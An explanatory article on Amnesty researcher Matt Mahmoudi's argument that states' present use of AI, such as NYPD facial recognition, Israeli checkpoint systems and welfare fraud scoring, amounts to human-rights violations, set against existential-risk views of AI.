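# Matt Mahmoudi on AI harms as human-rights violations

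## Who is Matt Mahmoudi, and what makes an AI harm a human-rights violation?

Matt Mahmoudi is a researcher and adviser on artificial intelligence and human rights at Amnesty International and an assistant professor in digital humanities at the University of Cambridge. Mahmoudi argues that the main dangers of AI are already here, in states' use of it to surveil, discriminate against and coerce people. On this view, these harms are human-rights violations because they breach duties that states owe people under human-rights law. Much of the public debate about AI is about how likely future disasters are, and Mahmoudi thinks it overlooks people AI is already hurting.

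### Career and books

Both posts appear to be current. In a November 2025 announcement of findings from a lawsuit against the New York Police Department (NYPD), Amnesty International (2025) gave Mahmoudi's title as "Researcher & Advisor on AI and Human Rights". In February 2026, Cambridge's Centre of Governance and Human Rights (2026) described Mahmoudi as leading Amnesty's research and advocacy on AI-driven surveillance. An undated biography at Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, also lists Mahmoudi as interim head of Amnesty's Silicon Valley Initiative. The 2025 and 2026 biographies omit that role, so it has probably lapsed. The University of Cambridge also lists Mahmoudi as an affiliated lecturer in its sociology department, teaching a course on control and resistance in digital societies.

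Mahmoudi was lead author of *Automated Apartheid* (2023), Amnesty's report on Israel's use of facial recognition against Palestinians, and co-edited *Resisting Borders and Technologies of Violence* (2024) with Mizue Aizeki and Coline Schupfer. Mahmoudi alone wrote *Migrants in the Digital Periphery* (2025), which grew out of doctoral research at Cambridge.

In that last book, Mahmoudi argues that cities buy digital services from technology companies in the name of helping migrants, and that the same services sort migrants, contain them and expose them to immigration enforcement. Mahmoudi calls the resulting position the "digital periphery". In a review of the book, Natalia Rabahi (2025) describes migrants who avoid apps that could help them find their way around a new city because they fear the apps will expose them. Mahmoudi denies that the racism in such systems is a technical error. The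 book belongs to the racial capitalism school of thought, which holds that capitalism has always profited from sorting people by race. Its two cases are New York and Berlin. In New York, Mahmoudi says, immigration officers monitor family-court data to find undocumented families. In Berlin, new digital projects for refugees appeared weekly in 2015 and 2016 and slowed once the media lost interest. Refugees there got more use out of ordinary Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Rabahi's one complaint is that Mahmoudi should have spent more time with diaspora communities to see how they use technology. This gap matters because whether these tools do migrants more harm than good depends partly on how migrants use them.

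The book's structural argument does not by itself establish that anyone broke the law. The evidence for that comes from Mahmoudi's work in his other job.

### How Amnesty Tech investigates

Amnesty Tech, the part of Amnesty that works on technology, became an independent programme in 2019, according to *Community Series*, a profile of its Security Lab. The lab investigates spyware and other attacks on activists and journalists. The programme has a staff of 30, according to the ACLU's page on Damini Satija, now its director. Satija joined to set up the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which studies how governments automate decisions about welfare, housing and other services. Mahmoudi works on police surveillance and the companies that supply it.

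Investigations often start with one person, as in a case Mahmoudi described in a 2023 interview with Satija for MIT Sloan Management Review's two-part podcast *Protecting Society From AI Harms*. In 2020, NYPD officers came to the home of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, and stayed for four hours. By Mahmoudi's account, they had no warrant and gave no clear reason for coming. Journalists at the scene helped establish that the officers had brought a printed facial recognition report. The software had identified Ingram from a protest where Ingram had carried a megaphone. Police later alleged that Ingram had held it too close to an officer's ear, a charge Mahmoudi calls bogus.

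One case does not show how common the practice is, so Amnesty filed a freedom of information request for the NYPD's records in September 2020. The NYPD refused, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, sued on Amnesty's behalf with the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In 2022 a court ordered the NYPD to disclose more than 2,700 records. One of them concerns two men in Times Square on New Year's Eve 2019. Police ran a facial recognition search on them in response to a complaint that they were not dancing and that one had been shouting into a phone "in a Middle Eastern language". Amnesty and its partner were campaigning for a ban while they read the files, and they chose which cases to publish. Still, a quotation from the police's own paperwork is good evidence that this search happened and of what prompted it.

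While the NYPD was withholding its records, Amnesty International also mapped the city's cameras, using a method described in *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*. More than 7,000 volunteers looked at Google Street View images of every intersection in New York and tagged over 25,500 public and private cameras. Assuming that the police's dome cameras had 4K resolution, Amnesty estimated that they could capture a face from about 120 metres away, roughly a city block. On that assumption, a protester walking from the nearest subway station to Washington Square Park would have been in view for about the whole route. For a similar walk near the Barclays Center in Brooklyn, the figure was about 95%. These estimates show that police could have run faces from those streets through facial recognition software, but not how often they did.

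Amnesty has since turned these methods into a manual for other groups, the *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025). It covers campaigning and litigation as well as research, because Amnesty wants its findings to lead to someone being held accountable.

### When a harm is a violation

A use of AI violates human rights when the law recognises a right that covers the case and the state interferes with that right, or fails to protect it, without adequate justification. Many AI harms do not meet this test. If a chatbot gives an investor bad advice, the investor loses money and may have a complaint against the company, but no state has broken a duty. By contrast, police who secretly scan a marcher's face can violate the marcher's right to privacy even if the marcher never notices any harm.

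Amnesty had settled on this approach by 2018, when it helped draft the Toronto Declaration on machine learning. In a commentary carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Amnesty recalled finding much interest in AI ethics but almost no mention of human-rights standards. Unlike ethical principles, which states can adopt or drop as they like, human-rights treaties are binding.

The argument that an AI harm violates human rights relies mainly on two treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and its companion, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Mahmoudi and Marlena Wisniak, another human-rights advocate, name both in Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* (2024). The civil and political covenant protects privacy and peaceful assembly, the rights most obviously at stake when police identify protesters. The economic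 and social covenant contains the right to social security, which matters when a welfare agency automates its decisions. Both forbid discrimination. Amnesty International UK gives the example of Denmark, whose welfare authority uses AI tools to flag people for benefit-fraud investigations. It says the system amounts to mass surveillance and risks discriminating against disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes. Each covenant binds only the states that have ratified it. Denmark has ratified both, but the United States has ratified only the civil and political one, so an American with the same complaint about a welfare algorithm has less international law to rely on.

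A state may restrict most of these rights if the restriction passes the necessity and proportionality test. The restriction must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must go no further than that aim requires. In a hypothetical case, the police in a city point cameras at a march of 10,000 people and compare every face with photographs of 20 suspects in violent crimes.

- **Legal basis.** The police need a law that permits the scanning, and it has to be clear enough for marchers to know what to expect. An internal memo is not enough. A general power to keep order probably isn't either.
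- **Legitimate aim.** Arresting violent suspects is a legitimate aim. Compiling a list of the mayor's opponents is not, and if that is the real purpose the scanning fails here.
- **Necessity.** The police have to show that gentler means would not work. If they already know where most of the suspects live, they can go and knock on the door.
- **Proportionality.** Suppose that three of the suspects are at the march. To find them, the police scan 9,997 other people. If the software wrongly matches one face in a thousand, it also flags about ten innocent marchers, so even if it catches all three suspects, more than three in four of its alerts are wrong. Some people will stay at home next time, and that loss to free assembly counts too.

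Better software would get rid of the ten false alerts but change nothing else. In the second part of the 2023 MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, a host asked Mahmoudi about a hypothetical facial recognition system that never made a mistake. He called the prospect "terrifying", because police with a record of targeting Black and Brown neighbourhoods could then do so precisely and at scale.

Amnesty goes further than the test alone. It holds that facial recognition for identification is mass surveillance and incompatible with human rights, so it wants a ban rather than a judgment on each deployment. The invented march supports that position fairly well. The position is harder to justify for a search that compares one photograph of a murder suspect with a file of past arrests, since far fewer bystanders are involved and there may be no less intrusive way to find the person. Such a search can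 still go wrong through a false match or a biased file, but those objections are different from the objection to scanning a crowd.

### What companies owe

States rarely build these systems themselves, and the covenants do not directly bind the companies that sell them. The standard for companies is the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which John Ruggie wrote as the UN's special representative on the subject and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles have three parts: the state's duty to protect people from abuses by others, including businesses; the company's responsibility to respect human rights; and victims' access to remedies, such as compensation, correction or an end to the practice.

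The company's responsibility applies wherever it operates, even where the government ignores its own obligations. In practice it means human-rights due diligence, the process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for its effects on human rights. Wisniak and Mahmoudi want AI developers to do this from the design stage until the system is retired. But the Principles are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them breaks no law unless a national law requires the same thing. For this reason lawyers usually say that states commit violations, while companies cause or contribute to abuses. Writers on AI often don't make this distinction. Just Security's *Introducing the Symposium on AI and Human Rights* (2024), for instance, assigns both governments and corporations "a duty to respect human rights".

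A small episode from 2025 shows how soft the responsibility is. On 10 July, Amnesty International wrote to two American companies, Palantir and Babel Street, about its research into the US government's use of AI tools to monitor migrants and student protesters. Palantir replied two weeks later, but Babel Street did not reply.

### Violation and risk

Calling the police visit to Ingram's home a violation means that Ingram had a right, the police breached it, and Ingram is owed a remedy. The risk of facial recognition, by contrast, depends on how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Analysts often multiply the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a million people counts the same as the certainty of harming a thousand. This is a sensible way to compare dangers when money and attention are limited, but it also allows a large enough benefit to others to outweigh the harm to Ingram.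 Human-rights law exists partly to stop governments from reasoning that way about individuals.

The argument is mostly about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI safety is the field and policy agenda that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, often with a focus on the most capable models. People in the field test, for example, whether a model deceives its overseers or would help someone build a weapon. Both definitions are compatible with the harms that Amnesty documents, and the dispute is over which harms should take priority and who decides. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 paper on narratives of AI risk, argues that these narratives carry their own assumptions and can narrow the range of policies that governments consider.

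The vocabularies of rights and risk each work poorly for the other's central case. Knowing the probability of a harm doesn't help Ingram establish who should make amends. Extinction would violate the right to life on the largest possible scale, but nobody would be left to claim a remedy, so anyone worried about it has to consider its likelihood in advance.

In practice the two overlap. Due diligence is itself a way of looking for harms before they happen. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling on states not to use AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, meanwhile, has logged Amnesty's findings on Palantir and Babel Street. It sorts reports into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could, but does not determine who broke a duty or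 what they owe.

### Where Mahmoudi makes the argument

Most of the relevant texts are joint or institutional work:

- *Automated Apartheid* (2023), an Amnesty report with Mahmoudi as lead author.
- *Protecting Society From AI Harms* (2023), the two-part podcast interview with Damini Satija.
- *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* (2024), the article with Marlena Wisniak, which takes on existential risk most directly.
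- *Resisting Borders and Technologies of Violence* (2024), edited with Mizue Aizeki and Coline Schupfer.
- *Migrants in the Digital Periphery* (2025), by Mahmoudi alone.

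## Why does Mahmoudi place the main danger of AI in its present use by states?

States can already arrest people, bar them from a street or take their children into care. Mahmoudi argues that AI lets states do these things faster and to more people, and that the quality of the software matters less than what the agency using it was already doing. If he is right, better software won't end the harm.

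The fullest version of this argument is in the 2023 podcast with Damini Satija for MIT Sloan Management Review. The two built on each other's answers, and parts of the argument are Satija's. In order, it runs like this:

1. An AI system includes the people who use it. Satija's example was a tool in San Francisco that was meant to help social workers talk to people who needed housing. The social workers instead used its output to decide who got help and who didn't. Mahmoudi called this kind of arrangement a sociotechnical system: a technology taken together with the people, institutions and rules that determine what it does in practice.
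2. What the system does matters more than its code, which Mahmoudi called "somewhat irrelevant". Mahmoudi's example was child-protection software, studied by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, that shows social workers a red signal when there seem to be too many reports about a child. Replacing the signal with a written description, Mahmoudi said, would not be enough to fix it.
3. Removing bias from the software therefore does not remove the harm. Satija accepted that engineers can reduce bias, but said that an agency can still use the corrected tool to discriminate. A family wrongly refused benefits may also have missed the rent by the time anyone reverses the decision.
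4. Deployment strengthens whatever the institution already does. Satija said that where the prevailing attitude is anti-immigrant, an immigration tool will put anti-immigrant policy into practice. Mahmoudi said that facial recognition puts the existing racism of police forces "on steroids".

Mahmoudi also wanted governments to regulate AI now, however large the models get, rather than wait to see how the technology turns out. Chatbot makers can always say that a product is unfinished and that more data will fix its faults, but people are already living with the effects.

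The claim that code is "somewhat irrelevant" goes too far if taken literally. If the San Francisco tool had produced a list of questions to ask, social workers would have found it much harder to treat its output as a yes or a no. Shervin Khodabandeh, one of the hosts, suggested safeguards of roughly this kind. But Mahmoudi needs only the weaker claim that code alone doesn't determine what a system does, and the housing case supports that well.

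The last step also depends on how the institution behaves. If AI strengthens what an agency already does, it should make a fair agency fairer, and Satija did say that technology could lift people out of disadvantage. Mahmoudi's conclusion therefore needs evidence that particular police forces and armies are treating people unjustly.

### The facial recognition tool that never errs

Mahmoudi called error-free facial recognition terrifying. In MIT Sloan Management Review's second episode, Mahmoudi said it would amount to a "digital stop and frisk", putting everyone in a virtual line-up without their knowledge. A government that had lost public support could use the same tool to find its opponents. Khodabandeh, who had raised the scenario, agreed that you can't separate the technology from whoever is using it.

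A perfectly accurate facial recognition tool would prevent harms caused by misidentification, but not those that follow from correct identification. *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight*, by Jakubowska, Maryam and Mahmoudi, mentions Robert Williams, a Detroit resident whom police arrested for a theft that someone else had committed. A perfect tool would have spared Williams, but it would not have helped Derrick Ingram, whom the software identified correctly.

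Mahmoudi supported the answer by saying that stop-and-frisk, in which officers stop, question and pat down people they find suspicious, targets "upward of 90% Black and Brown people". This is close to the official figure. NYPD data in Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022) show 13,459 stops in 2019, of which 11,850, or 88%, were of Black or Hispanic people. Including the 301 people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander brings the share just past 90%. About half of New Yorkers are Black or Hispanic. Mahmoudi was also right that most stops don't lead to an arrest, since about 64% ended with no arrest, no summons and no weapon found.

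These numbers alone do not prove Mahmoudi's explanation that the police find more crime in Black and Brown neighbourhoods because they look for it there. In the 2019 data, 64% of the Black people stopped and 62% of the white people stopped were cleared. If officers were stopping Black people on much weaker grounds, the gap would probably be wider. The comparison is weak, though, because officers also decide whom to arrest. Amnesty International also notes that the city's police commissioner apologised in March 2021 for the department's legacy of racialised policing, so the stop figures are not the only evidence for the premise.

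### New York's cameras

Ingram's case is Mahmoudi's main example of a correct match doing harm. After the police visit, according to Jakubowska and colleagues, Ingram fought a long legal battle to have the charges dropped. In Mahmoudi's account, the charge came only after the visit. If the police had first suspected Ingram of hurting an officer and then searched for a name, many defenders of facial recognition would call that ordinary police work. Mahmoudi campaigns against the software, and the example is much stronger if this account of the order of events is right.

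Amnesty surveyed the city's cameras to estimate how many other New Yorkers were exposed to the same treatment. Mahmoudi led the work, according to NY City Lens. Over ten weeks in 2021, three volunteers looked at each of 43,406 intersections and recorded what every camera they found was attached to. Amnesty used the middle of the three counts so that one volunteer's overcount couldn't inflate the total.

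Most of the roughly 25,500 cameras were probably private, since 87% were on buildings. Only 3,317 were on streetlights, traffic signals or poles, and 2,266 of those were domes, which the police or the transport department most likely own. The private cameras still matter because a system developed by Microsoft gives NYPD officers access to an estimated 20,000 public and private feeds. The survey almost certainly undercounted the cameras. After experts rechecked 104 intersections, Amnesty International estimated that the volunteers had found 23% to 100% of the public cameras and 24% to 46% of those on buildings.

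Amnesty then compared the public cameras with the NYPD's stops in 2019. For census tracts outside Manhattan with no public cameras nearby, its model estimates about 0.5 stops per 1,000 residents in mostly white tracts and about 1.4 in mostly Black or Hispanic ones. Each extra camera per 1,000 residents is associated with roughly 0.5 more stops per 1,000 residents in both kinds of tract.

So people who live where the police make more stops also live near more cameras. It is unclear whether one leads to the other. The model leaves out crime rates and the number of people passing through, and either could bring both more cameras and more officers to an area. The link was strongest for stops over assault, robbery, larceny and weapons, and there was no link for many other suspected crimes. This is roughly what one would expect if busy or violent streets get more of both. Amnesty also found that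 people stopped in heavily watched areas were no more likely to turn out innocent than people stopped elsewhere.

The evidence that cameras are concentrated in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods is more mixed than Amnesty's campaign page suggests. In Brooklyn and Queens, tracts with a larger share of Black and Hispanic residents were more likely to have many cameras. The Bronx showed the same pattern but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Manhattan showed a strong opposite pattern. Amnesty's explanation is that cameras there may be placed where the borough's many commuters and visitors go. That is plausible, but the campaign page cites the other three boroughs and leaves out Manhattan.

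### Hebron and East Jerusalem

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) covers a part of Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, where the state's control over people is far tighter. Some 33,000 Palestinians and 850 Israeli settlers live in this area, which is under full Israeli military control. The report also covers East Jerusalem, which Israel has annexed in breach of international law.

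In May and June 2022, Amnesty's researchers interviewed 21 people, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem. They surveyed cameras on foot in East Jerusalem but not in Hebron, where they judged it too dangerous for staff. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli army veterans, supplied testimony from soldiers, including a commander and two officers who had served in early 2022. Amnesty also verified 39 videos posted online, 15 of which showed Israeli forces detaining Palestinians, apparently with the help of surveillance technology.

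The report describes four systems:

- Wolf Pack is a military database meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank, including photographs, relatives, permits and whether the authorities want the person.
- Blue Wolf is a phone app that lets soldiers photograph Palestinians and look them up in that database. Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that it ranked units by how many faces they captured. The high score appears to have been more than 1,000 in a week, and commanders gave out prizes.
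- Red Wolf operates at checkpoints in Hebron. Cameras photograph each person who enters, and the software checks the face against stored records to help determine whether the person may pass. It also enrols unfamiliar faces without consent.
- Mabat 2000 is the Israeli police's camera network in Jerusalem's Old City, launched in 2000 and upgraded in 2018 to support facial recognition.

Only Palestinian residents of that part of Hebron have to use the checkpoints, and the databases contain only Palestinians. Amnesty concluded that the systems violate rights to privacy, equality, free movement and peaceful assembly, and help maintain apartheid, which international law defines as an institutionalised regime of domination by one racial group over another.

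The evidence for Red Wolf is fairly good, because two other soldiers independently corroborated the commander's description and residents said that soldiers identified them without seeing any papers. Amnesty is less sure how the systems are connected. The information looks similar, so Amnesty inferred that Red Wolf draws on the other two military systems. It also could not say for certain which companies supplied the facial recognition.

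Because the checkpoints are much older than the software, Mahmoudi's argument depends on what the software changed. It seems to have reduced the wait for some residents but made it harder for them to talk their way through. Two Palestinian activists told Amnesty that residents used to get through because soldiers half-recognised them, weren't very interested or chose to be lenient. Eyad, who had lived in the area for 13 years, said that soldiers can now tell residents they aren't in the database and stop them from going home. Soldiers also used to have to telephone an operator to consult Wolf Pack, often while a Palestinian waited for a very long time. The commander said that a face Red Wolf recognises now comes up green before the person shows any ID, which makes crossing quicker "in theory".

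Amnesty decided not to engage with Israeli officials during the research, citing the risk of leaks and the danger to its researchers. It wrote to the Israeli state on 19 April 2023 and had received no response when it published. The Israeli army had already said on its website that its Hebron systems help soldiers respond to incidents faster and at lower cost. Israeli forces had also acknowledged Blue Wolf in an instructional video, without confirming that it uses facial recognition.

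Amnesty accepts that some Israeli policies may have had legitimate security aims. In 2015, for instance, Israel tightened its closure of central Hebron during a wave of alleged, attempted and actual stabbings. But Amnesty considers the way Israel has carried out these policies grossly disproportionate and discriminatory. Israeli records would be needed to establish how many attacks the cameras have prevented and how many people Red Wolf has wrongly turned back.

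### Crimes solved and social workers helped

Police use facial recognition because it can identify a person in a video. The NYPD used it in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019. Amnesty International responds that there is no evidence it reduces crime, but a detective would want to know how many cases it helped to solve. Amnesty says it doesn't know where, when or why the police ran the search in most of the 22,000 cases. That is a fair complaint about secrecy, but it also means Amnesty can't say how many of them were like Ingram's.

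Individual cases can also be hard to classify. After a burglary at a French logistics company in 2019, the software listed 200 possible suspects. According to Jakubowska and colleagues, police charged one of them, "Mr H", without physical evidence, and the court refused to let the defence know how the system had compiled the list. Mr H got 18 months in prison. The court's refusal makes it difficult to tell whether this was a solved crime or a miscarriage of justice.

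Mahmoudi doesn't have to deny that the tools solve crimes, since in the error-free scenario they work perfectly. But states also have a duty to protect people from violence, so solved murders would count in favour of the software on human-rights grounds too. A case for banning it has to weigh that benefit, which Mahmoudi doesn't do in the podcast.

The other host, Sam Ransbotham, whose mother was a social worker in foster care, argued that the field has too few staff and too much work, so a flawed prediction might still be better than what happens now. Mahmoudi replied that in one programme Eubanks had studied, the state spent more on propping up a failed technology than it would have spent on hiring more social workers and equipping them properly. Mahmoudi thinks governments keep making this mistake because of what critics call techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve any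 social, political or economic problem.

This is a good answer where the tool has failed and the money could have gone to staff. It doesn't address a cheap tool that works tolerably well in an office that won't get more staff either way. To judge that case, someone would need to compare decisions made with and without the tool and count the children harmed in each group. Mahmoudi's example concerns cost and comes from a single programme.

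Investigations like Amnesty's have a similar limit. They can establish that a harm occurred and how, including which database a soldier consulted or what a resident could no longer do, but not how common it is. This is especially true when researchers choose places partly because surveillance there was reportedly growing, as Amnesty did with Hebron and East Jerusalem. Ranking state use of AI above other dangers would require estimating how many people each one affects and how badly, including dangers that haven't materialised. Mahmoudi offered no such comparison in the podcast. The cases are good evidence that states are doing serious harm with AI now, but much weaker evidence that this is the main danger.

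### Face scans by US immigration agents

More recent evidence from the United States, gathered by others, fits Mahmoudi's argument. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE’s Capacity for Abuse* (2026) describes operations by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in Minnesota in December 2025 and January 2026. Agents surveilled observers and protesters and sometimes drove to observers' homes. Journalists also reported seeing agents apparently scan residents' faces with Mobile Fortify, a government app that reportedly checks faces and fingerprints against federal databases.

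This clearly resembles Ingram's case, but Human Rights Watch does not say that agents used face scans to find anyone's address. They could have got the addresses another way, for example from licence plates.

Agents making arrests without warrants have also sometimes relied on the Mobile Fortify app over documents such as a birth certificate, according to *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026), a policy brief by a master's student at the University of Michigan. The brief adds that the software is less accurate on darker skin. Better software would reduce the wrong matches, but it would also make it easier for agents to identify the people who come out to watch them.

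ICE now has far more money to spend on such tools. According to Gibbons-Shapiro, its budget rose from $9.8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $85.1 billion in 2025. A bill to limit the use of Mobile Fortify was introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2026 but had made no progress by June.

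## How does Mahmoudi answer those who put existential risk first?

Someone who puts existential risk first can accept everything Amnesty found in New York and Hebron and still say that human extinction would be worse. Mahmoudi's main reply is *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a 2024 article he wrote with Marlena Wisniak for Just Security. They object to what happens to everyone else's concerns when governments and companies talk about extinction. They don't estimate its probability or argue that it is low.

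In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend evaluating particular risks separately from the politics of risk. Mahmoudi and Wisniak write almost entirely about the politics, so everything they say could be true even if the chance of extinction were 10%.

They were responding to a debate that grew quickly in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023, *Views on AI aren't binary*). In May, more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley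 Park, where 28 governments signed a declaration on AI's dangers.

### Did talk of extinction displace documented harms?

Mahmoudi and Wisniak say that interest in generative AI has shifted the debate from real-world harm to "so-called 'existential risk'". Before that, they say, people working on AI governance focused on harms that researchers and campaigners had documented, and on remedies such as bans on biometric surveillance.

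Damini Satija made the same complaint just before the Bletchley summit in Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023). Satija asked the British government, which was hosting the summit, not to be led by "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" at the expense of people AI was already hurting. A week earlier the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promoted AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters. Satija replied that Britain's welfare department had already tried such technology and had unfairly put disabled people under investigation.

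That shows inconsistency, but not that worry about extinction caused the neglect. Mahmoudi and Wisniak themselves say that recent AI laws and agreements exempt some of the most harmful uses partly because of national security concerns and a sense that widespread AI is inevitable. Governments would have had both reasons even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Some governments also attended to both kinds of harm. In the same week as the summit, the United States issued an executive order on AI. David Nolan and Hajira Maryam, who worked with Satija at Amnesty, praised it in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* for addressing the use of AI in housing, policing, healthcare and work. The best evidence that lawmakers were distracted may come from Satija, who told MIT Sloan Management Review in 2023 that European officials in the last phases of drafting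 the EU's AI Act did not know how to fit generative AI into it. Satija blamed their habit of following whatever technology was fashionable. But these officials were distracted by ChatGPT and its rivals, not by the risk of extinction.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause and, in the second and third experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would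 matter.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The second experiment gave some support to Mahmoudi's view. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

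This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger is in the news. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a year of news coverage, since participants read five headlines once. Mahmoudi and Wisniak were also complaining mainly about policy. A minister can devote a summit to extinction while voters still worry about their jobs, and a survey of voters would not detect that.

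The survey helps Mahmoudi in one respect, because participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise concludes that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. If these findings are right, the Bletchley agenda did not closely match what the public cared about.

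Spending could also show whether concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in Science excerpted on the Social Science Research Council's website, reported that big AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the models behind systems like ChatGPT. These reports don't show where the money would have gone otherwise, and the companies might have cut those teams anyway. Bristow and colleagues note that some people worried about existential risk dispute that their side has more resources. To settle the question, someone would have to track spending on both kinds of work over several years and see whether one grew at the other's expense.

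### Whose narrative is it?

Mahmoudi and Wisniak say the new debate mirrors the tech industry's narrative about AI. Nolan and Maryam had used almost the same words about Bletchley in PoliticsHome, so this was already an established position at Amnesty when Mahmoudi adopted it.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that campaigns on automated decisions, suggests why a company would want people to think its product might kill them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) point out that extinction is a risk with no effect on a company's accounts. If AI stays under control, the company has lost nothing, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. A ban on facial recognition, by contrast, would reduce its makers' sales next year.

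That is a reason to be suspicious of executives, but many people who aren't executives share the worry. Brauner and Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and gather signatures for it, reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. It is also hard to see the pause letter as convenient for the labs, since it asked them to stop their most valuable work for half a year. And a warning can be correct even if it is useful to a company.

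Mahmoudi and Wisniak find it ironic that many people who signed the pause letter had built the technology and kept developing and investing in it. They name nobody, but Elon Musk is an obvious example. He signed in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman, writing for Amnesty International in June 2023, had already made this point about the extinction statement. They called it a "brutal double irony" that the companies giving the warning had built the technology and also had the power to make it safer.

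The charge of hypocrisy is fair against some of these people, but they may still have been right about the danger. A less damning explanation of their behaviour is that a lab that stops on its own falls behind labs that carry on, so its owner might sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to go first. Either way, voluntary promises from AI companies offer little protection, and Amnesty was already arguing for binding law on other grounds.

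Mahmoudi and the people who signed the pause letter are closer here than their language suggests, since both want society to be able to refuse a technology. Mahmoudi and Wisniak take up neo-Luddism, the view that a technology should be judged by the politics and power behind it and refused where it harms people. They want to draw a "red line" around areas of life where AI is unwelcome. The signatories wanted a six-month pause, for different reasons.

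### Safety for whom?

Mahmoudi and Wisniak's most persuasive claim is that the debate on AI risk leaves out the people AI will affect most, including migrants and refugees, racialised and disabled people, women, children and people on low incomes. According to Nolan and Maryam, a few civil society groups, mostly British think tanks and academics, got last-minute invitations to Bletchley, and no human-rights group attended.

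Extinction would affect everyone equally, but the people working to prevent it don't therefore represent everyone. Somebody still has to decide which systems to test and which harms to count. A disabled person who had been through a mistaken fraud investigation, for example, would probably have raised concerns about Sunak's plans for benefit claimants.

Nolan and Maryam worried that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would concentrate on "frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. An institute with that remit would have had no reason to examine systems from Amnesty's cases like the checkpoint software in Hebron, the NYPD's face searches or a welfare agency's fraud scores, because none of these is a frontier model. In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy, in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), saw the new name as a potentially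 dangerous narrowing of focus.

Mahmoudi and Wisniak conclude that AI safety is worth pursuing only if it puts the safety of every group first. Most people in the field could agree if this means that public bodies concerned with AI safety should also examine police and welfare systems. Bristow and colleagues make the related point that using "safety" to cover only extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people the police stop. But Mahmoudi and Wisniak's claim is much too strong if it means that work on extinction has no value until every group is safe from present harms, because a test that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects migrants too.

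### Do the two kinds of harm have the same causes?

Brauner and Chan answer the charge of distraction mainly by arguing that present and future harms share root causes. Engineers don't know how to build AI systems that reliably do what they intend. Companies and agencies also face pressure to deploy quickly and are rarely held to account when things go wrong. Brauner and Chan think both problems will get worse as the systems become more powerful, and could end in extinction.

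To illustrate the engineering problem, they describe an algorithm that a health system used to decide which patients needed extra care. The algorithm estimated need from past spending. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them, although nobody had instructed it to. To illustrate the pressure to deploy, they cite the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud on the basis of AI risk profiles. Satija used the same scandal to argue against the Bletchley agenda.

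The health example fits their argument well, but it isn't typical of Mahmoudi's cases. When the NYPD identified Derrick Ingram, the software did what the police wanted. Red Wolf, the checkpoint system in Hebron, recognises Palestinians, as it is meant to. Technical work on AI safety won't help people in these cases, because the harm comes from what the operator wants. If engineers learned to build AI that followed its operator's intentions perfectly, these systems would work better and the people subject to them would be worse off.

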